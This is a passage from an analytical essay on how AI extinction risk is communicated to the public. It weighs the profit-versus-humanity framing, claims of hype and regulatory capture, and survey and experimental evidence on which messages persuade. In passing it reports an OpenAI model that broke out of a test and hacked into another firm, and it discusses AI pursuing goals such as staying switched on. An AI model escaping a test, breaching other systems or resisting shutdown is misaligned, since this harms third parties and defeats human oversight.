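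The distraction charge is about how much attention a problem gets, so it could be correct even if the danger is real. It is also hard to establish. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became no less concerned about current harms, which is evidence against one worry driving out the other in an individual reader. Legislators and newspapers are different because their time and space are limited. The drafting of Europe's rules on emotion AI suggests that a speculative fear can take up space in a bill and that campaigners can reclaim that space.

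### Predictions without evidence

The charge that the predictions lack evidence is about the danger itself, not about profit. Ball complains that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hack, and Ball says he could have made up that story himself without inside knowledge. Leigh Phillips reported in Jacobin that Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, also wanted to know the mechanism and asked whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a deadly virus.

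These critics are right that the numbers are guesses, as Hinton admits, but without a calculation there is no more reason to say 0.1% than 10%. They are also right that warnings often leave out the argument for extinction risk, so a newcomer who hears only the number has not heard that argument. Phillips also concedes that earlier predictions of doom did not come true, such as those about overpopulation or the Large Hadron Collider creating black holes that would swallow the earth. He replies that past false alarms do not rule out a real danger.

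Seymour's article in Jacobin makes an argument about the machines themselves. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers talk about its goals because doing so helps them predict its behaviour, but then treat those goals as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on. This would defeat the extinction argument if it required a machine with wishes, but MIRI's version requires only a certain kind of behaviour. A program trained only to win at chess will protect its queen, although nobody gave it that goal, because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. It is reasonable to ask whether AI systems behave this consistently outside a game, but knowing how much money their makers hope to earn doesn't help answer that question.

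Other sceptics say that the systems are too weak to be dangerous. Perhaps the best known are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose 2025 book *The AI Con*, according to Phillips, describes AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. That view has become very hard to defend. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The result undermines the assumption behind the word "criti-hype", that the companies are wildly exaggerating what they can build. It doesn't prove the extinction argument, because a very capable system might still be easy to control.

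### The charge of regulatory capture

Lovely noted in 2024 that Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up a suspicion that began among critics on the left. People on the right and in parts of the industry usually express it as an accusation of regulatory capture. Strictly, the term means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to police, but in arguments about AI it generally means that big companies are asking for rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

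VandeHei and Allen describe the most prominent example. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that these are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but a business with many small custom models can't. For example, a hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

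Sacks had already answered an earlier call for a slowdown in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies they were the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. He said they didn't need a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process to replace their ordinary liability for harmful products. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says of the danger itself, "I think this is becoming a panic."

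People who want strict rules can share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Observers with no obvious stake are also quick to suspect the companies. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes VandeHei and Allen on the companies' pleas and adds only one sentence, suggesting that perhaps the companies just want to block new competitors.

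Sacks is right about fixed costs, and anyone drafting a law should worry about them. His point applies best to paperwork and audits. A mandatory wait between models, or a government veto over training, would fall mainly on the companies that train the most powerful systems, including the one whose chief executive proposed it. A general slowdown might still suit whoever is already ahead. Exempting small models would not be a simple solution, because safety advocates worry about models that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

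Lovely points out in The Obsolete Newsletter that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which he calls the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States. Companies that wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors might have been expected to welcome the bill. Curi's reporting from 2026 suggests that they may instead prefer weak rules to strong ones. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. Anthropic, which had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, put forward a bill that would have done so, and one of its policy officials then walked back parts of it. Lobbying for the least expensive version of a law doesn't rule out a sincere fear of extinction.

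Sacks suggests that the companies just stop. Smith replies that people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will build superintelligence if they don't, and a voluntary pause across such a large field seems to him impossible to coordinate. Seymour warns that this argument can also serve as an excuse, and outsiders can't tell whether a company believes it. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, which is a real sacrifice in a race, but not a large one for a company that thinks AI might kill everyone.

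### What executives say and what they gain

If fear of extinction were good for technology companies, we would expect their leaders to spread it. In late 2024, Lovely checked this for The Obsolete Newsletter by collecting what the heads of the largest firms had said on the subject. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current Big Tech leader who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk.

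Most of the others played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven and said he had never once worried about it. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so hardly anyone had more to gain from AI hype. There were partial exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google said humanity might lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

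Lovely also found a reason why a company might want less talk of extinction. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He brought Yann LeCun, among others, for support. LeCun, who worked for Meta for years, later became one of the most vocal critics accusing AI leaders of spreading fear to capture regulators. If a commercial motive discredits warnings about AI, it should also discredit reassurances.

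The survey refutes the idea that Big Tech as a whole invented the danger, but it is weaker evidence against a narrower suspicion about the newer laboratories. They had to attract money and talented researchers away from giants such as Google, and may have found a frightening mission useful. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his best-known essay of 2024 didn't mention extinction. One reader told Lovely that Altman looked just like someone who had hyped the risk to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, and thought OpenAI had gained more than anyone from the hype. He guessed, though, that Altman had believed what he said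 in 2015.

Part of the survey is now out of date. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours one Saturday in September, even if that reduced growth. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios around the start of December that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither the companies' warnings nor their silence gives much support to the cynical theory, because it explains both equally well: the companies raised the alarm when they needed founders' money, went quiet when they feared regulation, and raised it again as share offerings approached.

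### One premise, two conclusions

On 8 September 2026, Jacobin published an article by Lovely arguing that managing AI's risks would mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Eight days later it published Seymour's essay. Both writers assume that AI companies pursue profit. Lovely uses that assumption, as he did in his 2024 cover story, to explain why the companies would build something dangerous, while Seymour uses it to explain why they would talk as if they had. Both can be right about the companies, so the claim about motive can't settle whether the danger is real.

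Suppose the invented newcomer, who began with a 10% estimate that advanced AI would be deadly, hears AI companies warn of extinction. She thinks they would do so eight times in ten if the danger were real and two times in ten if it weren't, so her estimate rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Then somebody persuades her that the companies would give the warning eight times in ten either way, because it is profitable. This suspicion should return her estimate to 10% but no lower, because a warning that is equally likely whether or not the danger is real is not evidence of safety.

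She also knows that the companies are building the technology, and distrust changes what she can infer from that as well. Treating the building and the warning as separate pieces of evidence gives these results:

| What the newcomer believes | Chance that AI is deadly |
|---|---|
| Companies rarely build deadly things and seldom give false warnings | 4% |
| Companies rarely build deadly things and almost never give false warnings | 18% |
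| Companies build and say whatever pays | 9% |

The first row assumes a 10% chance that companies would build a deadly system and a 20% chance of a false warning. The second row lowers the chance of a false warning to 4%. The last row represents the cynical view, with a 90% chance that companies would build a deadly system. Becoming cynical more than doubles the estimate of someone who starts in the first row, but halves the estimate of someone who starts in the second. Lovely's readers and Seymour's could therefore learn the same thing about the companies and reasonably move in opposite directions, depending on how much they had relied on the companies' word.

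The 9% in the last row is below the original 10% only because even these companies are slightly less likely to build a deadly system than a safe one. Distrust of the warnings could lower the estimate further only if companies were more likely to warn when their product was harmless. Serazio comes close to claiming this when he writes that the sales pitch has grown more frenzied as the industry's finances have become more precarious. A company with a disappointing product might need a more exciting story, but a critic who relies on this needs evidence about the technology to show that the product is disappointing.

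Readers may well go further than the arithmetic allows and treat a suspicious warning as a false one. Jones describes something close to this. He writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he has no idea whether it is really catastrophic or whether a share offering is coming soon. He still thinks the threat of rogue AI building bioweapons is serious, so his suspicion has confused him but has not made him dismiss the danger. Experiments on source credibility could show how common each reaction is among newcomers. Lovely advises paying more attention to people with special knowledge and nothing to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who never joined Big Tech and has warned of extinction since 2023.

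## The view that a simple frame sends readers to look further

Lovely's advice about whom to trust helps only newcomers who go on to hear from someone like Bengio. Some campaigners expect a fair number to do so, and think this largely excuses a crude first text. In their view, a writer can understate the danger, or leave out most of the argument for it, because people who would have ignored the full case will read the simple version, get curious and become more worried as they learn more.

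*Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* (NickGabs, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2022, urged campaigners to say more often that "AI developers are gambling with the fate of humanity for the sake of profit". The argument rests on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a deal. NickGabs reasoned that companies will spend too little on safety because a company that built a safe superhuman system would keep much of the gain, while one that built a deadly system would bear only a tiny part of the loss. NickGabs admitted that this implies only that companies will be careless with whatever dangers there are, not that AI could cause extinction, but thought it was still worth convincing people of.

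The same day, a commenter called rodeo_flagellum added that newcomers generally won't believe someone who opens by telling them that AI may well wipe out humanity, perhaps within 25 years. The commenter suggested that talk of reckless companies could serve as a "conversational cushion", after which newcomers might think about the risk for themselves or search online, and conclude that the danger of extinction is real. This is a hunch, since the commenter admitted to not having thought about it very deeply.

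*Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage*, a forum post from spring 2023, makes a similar case without mentioning profit. Its author thought first-time readers would remember little except that AI could kill everyone, so mistakes of detail hardly mattered. Technical people who wanted more would find one of the good explainers, and policymakers would call experts. This version requires less of ordinary readers, who don't have to look anything up. It also has the first text mention extinction, which NickGabs's argument doesn't need.

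### People who went looking

Some people who became curious about AI risk have read further and been convinced. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, Mike describes reading *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, in May 2025. It scared him and made him curious. He read books and research papers and took a course, and within six months he had decided to move his career into AI safety. An Australian maths teacher describes a similar path in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, from learning about the risk mainly through posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate takes place, to helping found PauseAI Australia and contacting politicians.

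John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until 2023, when he came across an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

None of these people says that a story about greedy companies got them started. Mike and Sherman both began with much blunter warnings. *AI 2027* includes an ending in which AI kills almost everyone, and Yudkowsky wrote in his article that he expected every human being to die. Sherman now tells campaigners to raise the subject of extinction through "side roads" such as worries about jobs and children, although he himself started with a direct warning about it.

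People who read about AI risk and decide it is nonsense seldom write about it, so the written accounts can't show what share of people who look further end up worried. If anything, the accounts are evidence for stating the danger directly.

### Four conditions

For the looking-further argument to work, a reader has to notice the text, search for more, find the extinction argument and find it convincing.

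The frame is probably best at getting attention. A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* guessed that even a typical Google engineer would be moved more by being accused of serving an evil capitalist machine than by any technical argument about powerful AI. But that accusation was about harm to minorities, and it competed with the extinction argument for the engineer's attention.

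Soares (2025), in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, doubts that a softer opening gets more attention. He thinks the concerns that campaigners choose because they seem palatable, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, often aren't palatable, and that people are usually willing to discuss whatever really worries the speaker. This criticism applies to the profit-versus-humanity frame only when a writer discusses the companies' greed instead of extinction.

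Attention doesn't necessarily lead people to look further. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, which accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", had more than 150 million views when Fortune (2026) covered it. The magazine's AI reporter complained that posts like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That is one journalist's impression, but anxious people could as easily look away as look for more, and we can't tell from the number of views which they did. Distrust of companies isn't always enough either. Lovely's friend deeply distrusted them but had never looked into the danger from AI until Lovely's book came along.

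Readers who look further may not find the extinction argument, depending on what they search for. One supporter of NickGabs's proposal offered a 60-second pitch that said big corporations care more about profits than safety, and compared the problem to online privacy in the 1990s. The pitch never mentions extinction, so anyone who followed it up would probably look for something like data breaches. Campaigners keep pages for people who want to know more, such as PauseAI's *Learn why AI safety matters*, which lists organisations working on the problem and suggests what to do next. A writer can make the search much easier by linking to a page like that.

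Finally, the argument has to convince someone who may be reading alone. *Effective Persuasion for AI Alignment Risk* recommends starting from premises that most people accept, such as a machine's advantages in speed and memory, and arguing about the size of the risk once they take it seriously. This is sensible advice for a conversation, where the speaker can answer objections, but someone following up an article has only what their search turns up.

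### A thousand readers

The following numbers are invented to show how the conditions combine. Suppose 1,000 newcomers read an accessible text that uses the frame, and another 1,000 read a direct statement that AI could kill everyone, with the reasons.

| | Accessible frame | Direct statement |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with the text | 300 | 100 |
| Search for more | 60 (20% of those engaged) | 40 (40%) |
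| Become convinced | 30 (50% of searchers) | 24 (60%) |
| Search but remain unconvinced | 30 | 16 |

The direct statement has higher percentages because the few people who keep reading something so blunt are probably interested already. They also know what to search for.

The accessible frame convinces six more people. If s is the share of its engaged readers who search, it wins only when

300 × s × 0.5 > 24,

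which means that more than 16% have to search. The lead is fragile because the three numbers multiply, so a fall of one fifth in any of them removes it. With 240 people engaged instead of 300, or 40% of searchers convinced instead of 50%, the accessible frame also gets 24.

Some searches end in dismissal. Suppose that all the unconvinced searchers decide the danger is nonsense. The accessible frame then produces 30 believers and 30 dismissers, and the direct statement produces 24 and 16. A campaigner who thinks each dismissal cancels out a conviction would score them at 0 and 8, and choose the direct statement. More generally, if a dismissal does d times as much harm as a conviction does good, the accessible frame wins when

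30 − 30d > 24 − 16d,

or when d is below about 0.43.

A value of 1 for d is probably too high, because most of these readers didn't believe in the danger beforehand. But people who have "looked into it" may be harder to persuade next time, and may put off their friends. Nobody has measured d, and a campaigner who counts only the converts is in effect setting it to zero.

The table also leaves out readers whom the first text convinces without a search. The direct statement includes the extinction argument, so it could easily convince 6 of the 60 engaged readers who don't search, which would raise its total to 30, the same as the accessible frame's. The accessible frame leaves 240 engaged readers who don't search, and many of them may respond with redirection because they haven't read the argument.

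### Where the search can go wrong

A story about greed may make newcomers curious and then satisfy that curiosity. This is a problem for the frame's supporters, because Lovely's approach works by explaining why anyone would build dangerous AI, and people don't look up questions they think have been answered. An anonymous commenter on *Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* objected that talk of externalities makes the problem sound easy once governments step in, when some researchers think AI would be very hard to control even if humanity built it slowly and together. Readers who think they know who is to blame and how to fix the problem have little reason to read about how companies train AI.

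One reply is that the greed explanation is incomplete and leads readers to another question. The same commenter pointed out that extinction would be bad for selfish people too, whereas a cigarette company can profit while its customers get cancer. A curious reader might wonder how greed could lead anyone to risk their own life. NickGabs replied that an entirely selfish person might accept a 10% chance of death for a 90% chance of enormous wealth and control over the future, but would refuse if they also counted everyone else's deaths. That answer raises the question of where the 10% comes from, which leads back to the extinction argument. A writer who wants people to look further could therefore leave the question open.

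Readers may also look for the wrong thing. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the press mostly covered it as a corporate drama about leadership battles and sidelined AI safety. A reader who learned from the frame to look for bad behaviour by companies could read a lot of that coverage without learning how an AI system might escape control.

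Even a serious article about the danger of AI can prompt readers to talk about money. *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* collects the most recommended comments on Ezra Klein's sympathetic 2023 column about AI risk. The fourth most popular, with 682 recommendations, said that tech workers come to the Bay Area to get rich, and concluded, "It's not AI that will destroy humanity. It's capitalism." The most popular, with 910, compared humanity to a parent whose daughter is about to start winning all their games. Recommendations are a poor measure of belief, but a comment about the danger itself could at least be popular with those readers.

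One reply to this objection is that some scandals lead readers to the danger. Coxon's resignation was a story about company misconduct, but his post also said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers who looked into it could find The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which explained that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he hadn't called it fake. A writer who uses the frame can choose examples like this, or the OpenAI model that hacked into another firm, instead of a boardroom quarrel.

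Finally, newcomers who look further may first find claims that the warnings are marketing. In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe describes tracking about 3,400 articles, videos and other items on AI over six months for MIRI's communications team. He had an AI model list the assumptions behind each item and then group them week by week. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April 2026, items that treated AI as a threat to human survival increased modestly. Soon far more items called such fears dangerous scaremongering or a cynical way to raise company valuations. Howe calls his method crude, and he was introducing a news site meant to solve the problem. Even so, his findings suggest that these dismissals may be especially common in the weeks when newcomers are most likely to search.

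The press coverage post predicted a friendlier reception. Its guess was that fewer than a quarter of articles would be hostile, and that a bad first impression would matter little because the next few articles would be serious. If a quarter were hostile and the articles were independent, someone who read three would have a 1 in 64 chance of finding them all hostile. But journalists tend to follow each other after a big news event, and many people will read only one article.

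Readers who keep looking can find evidence against the marketing theory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Mike's essay cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up about $2 million when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely. Both men could still be wrong about the danger. Howe's remedy is to give newcomers a clear place to start. His team's site, AI StopWatch, publishes short posts with little jargon, and he wanted it to be something he could recommend to his mother.

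Readers who look further can also become convinced of the danger and still act in ways that campaigners regret. In the discussion of press coverage, one commenter pointed out that people worried about unsafe AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then built systems that the commenter considered unsafe. Few newcomers could start an AI laboratory, so this matters less for a mass audience than it did for the small, technical audience that read the early warnings. But ordinary readers who are convinced of the danger may still accept the excuse Seymour described, that conscientious people must build the technology first.

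## Whether other ways of describing AI risk persuade more people

The profit-versus-humanity frame could be worth using even if it persuades few newcomers, as long as other messages persuade fewer. Campaigners who dislike it mostly favour one of two alternatives. MIRI wants writers to state the extinction argument directly. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works to engage the public with AI, wants them to begin with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or children who grow attached to chatbots. Researchers have tested both kinds of message on thousands of people. Messages about extinction did badly when researchers asked what would make people act, and rather better when they asked what people believed.

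### Stating the extinction argument directly

MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and the danger of extinction is the only obvious justification for such a drastic step. A parent who worries about chatbots has good reason to want age limits, and someone who resents billionaires has good reason to want to tax them, but neither has much reason to want a worldwide halt to a technology that might cure diseases. A campaigner who wins them over on those grounds still has to argue about extinction later, and by then they may feel that they agreed to support something else.

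Nate Soares of MIRI argues in his essay on courage that listeners are good at noticing embarrassment, so a speaker who brings up extinction apologetically shows them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. If he is right, some of the campaigners who report that talk of extinction puts people off may be describing the effect of their own nervousness. Tests of written messages avoid this problem because they involve no speaker.

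Wilson offers some evidence for directness from a pilot study, in which people spent three minutes reading an explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The explainer drew on Ajeya Cotra's comparison of people who train AI to a child who inherits an enormously valuable company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell an honest candidate from one putting on an act to get the job.

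These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. People who have just read a persuasive article may tell the researcher who gave it to them that it worked. Testing a single text also can't show that its directness moved readers, since an article about greedy companies might have moved 60%.

### Starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for emphasising present harms because they think most people struggle to take in a warning about extinction. According to psychology's terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, and one easy defence is to dismiss the reminder. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. And they engage most readily with things they can connect to their own lives, which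 is hard to do with a machine takeover because nobody has experienced one.

Nuclear war doesn't fit this theory well. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, among the films that roused the public. They reply that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that many millions of people had lived through the devastation of the Second World War. That's reasonable, but it implies that the barrier could come down as AI incidents pile up. The OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked into another firm gave people an example to picture that they didn't have when Trippenbach and colleagues were writing.

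The three explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

There is stronger evidence about what already worries people. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. AI itself ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most of the public sees AI as one part of a system that is making life harder and less secure, rather than as a separate issue.

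Trippenbach and colleagues advise only against starting with extinction, so a writer who starts with jobs can still blame companies. In the same survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A focus group member from Illinois raised the profit motive unaided, complaining that rich people and "tech bros" just see "dollar signs". Some campaigners deliberately combine everyday concerns with criticism of companies. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* reports a push to present AI as something that affects "people's material lives". In it, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, objects to the power that AI gives technology companies as well as the money.

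They hope anger about a narrow harm will produce laws that also help with the risk of extinction, though they don't expect talk about jobs to convince anyone of that risk. For example, public outrage over teenagers who killed themselves after becoming absorbed in chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against far more capable systems.

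In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder new to AI safety cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had pushed, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Act that followed went well beyond her case, giving platforms duties to moderate content and verify ages, and ministers and the regulator have been able to extend it since. The founder admits that the least proven part of the argument is how far laws won this way overlap with the laws that advanced AI requires.

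Trippenbach and colleagues similarly admit that campaigns about present harms could stall at age restrictions on chatbots, or could provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 readers, a message about jobs gets 100 to contact a legislator, and a message about extinction gets 30, all of whom ask for limits on dangerous systems. The message about jobs does more to reduce the risk of extinction only if more than 30 of its 100 people end up supporting laws that limit dangerous systems as well as protect jobs, and nobody knows what the real proportion would be.

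### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

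This technique is MaxDiff, and it has a real advantage over asking for ratings. Many people will give every message a high score if the survey lets them, whereas MaxDiff forces them to choose. Each respondent saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 came up about 3,500 times across the survey. The simplest way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

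If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times out of 3,500 and as least compelling 500 times, it would score +0.2. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme is fairly reliable however it is worded. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranking last.

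Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Jobs performed best, although that looks less impressive given the focus groups, where people cared a lot about employment but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

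The messages were very short. One, about mental health, was 14 words long and written in the voice of somebody who had found AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The researchers kept the others as close to that length as they could. Fourteen words are enough to state that AI might kill everyone, but not to explain why. Supporters of MIRI could fairly object that the test compared slogans and didn't test their argument. Still, most people first encounter the danger as a slogan or a headline, so a theme that does badly at that length is at a real disadvantage.

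The therapist message did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. With only three messages in a theme, the wording of one can matter that much. Trippenbach and colleagues still found that the theme generally mattered more than the tactic.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss several tactics, including warnings of risk, appeals to consensus and storytelling. They don't discuss blame as a tactic or compare messages that accuse companies with messages that don't, so their study doesn't show whether blaming companies helped. The theme closest to the profit-versus-humanity frame is inequality, which did poorly overall, though people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more than to anything else. But a message about inequality needn't accuse anyone or mention extinction, so its low score is at most a hint that economic resentment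 by itself motivates people less than fear for their jobs.

MaxDiff also has limits that a better set of messages wouldn't fix. Its scores are relative, so someone who would rate four messages 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 makes the same choices as someone who would rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first person might act on any of them and the second would probably act on none. Some theme has to come last, even if all six work. People also see the messages side by side, whereas a newcomer usually sees one at a time and can't compare it with a message about children.

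Above all, the respondents were predicting their own behaviour. They didn't have to sign anything, and the exercise didn't measure whether a message changed their beliefs. Someone who already accepts that AI could kill everyone might find a message about extinction uncompelling because it is familiar, or because signing a petition seems an absurd response to it. MaxDiff records that person the same way as someone who thinks the idea is ridiculous.

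### Eleven arguments and a real petition

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), the protest research organisation Social Change Lab describes testing 11 arguments on 3,467 people. The arguments ranged from environmental damage and job losses to surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the researchers measured how willing people were to act after reading, and gave them a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed it.

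On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are probably relative to the highest one, since it is exactly 100. The 14 isn't a percentage of readers, and the gap in actual signatures might be large or small.

Extinction came last in two countries with two different methods, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of MaxDiff. The results were less consistent on which theme works best. Jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. The environment, which came first in the British test, wasn't among the six American themes. People can readily name a worry without being moved to act on it, and this may be true of jobs.

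The founder thinks these results match behaviour outside surveys. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since marching through London takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a minute. The people in Pennsylvania also had a specific building to stop. A campaign about extinction has no similar local decision for people to oppose, so it may struggle to get them to act even when they believe the risk is real.

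The founder also cites Seismic's survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, as showing that this concern has held steady at around 60%. Both use their figure to argue that talking about extinction hasn't worked. The figures differ too much for either to be good evidence of what that talk achieved, and other events would also have affected public opinion over those years.

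Social Change Lab's findings about emotions matter more for the profit-versus-humanity frame. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on a harm arriving now, and on one that threatened others they felt responsible for. The extinction argument doesn't fit any of these findings well, because it describes a future accident and often has no culprit. The profit-versus-humanity frame gives people someone to be angry with. It also describes a present wrong, since companies are taking the risk today even if the catastrophe is years away.

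This is probably the best experimental reason to expect the frame to get people to act, but it is indirect. Social Change Lab randomly assigned which argument people saw, but not how angry they became. People who anger easily may also be more likely to sign petitions, in which case making a calm person angry would have less effect than the result implies. A signature on a petition for AI regulation could also reflect either acceptance or redirection.

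People in the trial who read about AI in warfare reportedly became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. Perhaps reading about weapons helped them see how a machine could kill large numbers of people, which a bare mention of extinction doesn't explain. If so, explaining how AI could cause extinction might convince more readers of the risk than telling them who is to blame.

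Social Change Lab's director warned in the project's funding application, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in a controlled setting might not get people to act outside it. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is real behaviour, but it is one of the easiest actions to take.

### What extinction headlines do to belief

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, measured belief more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They ran three survey experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance.

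Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't distort the comparison.

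Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large an impact each would have. The first study used only the capability question, the second replaced it with likelihood and impact, and the third used all of them. Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential threats changed as follows:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
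|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
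| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted figures apply a stricter test.

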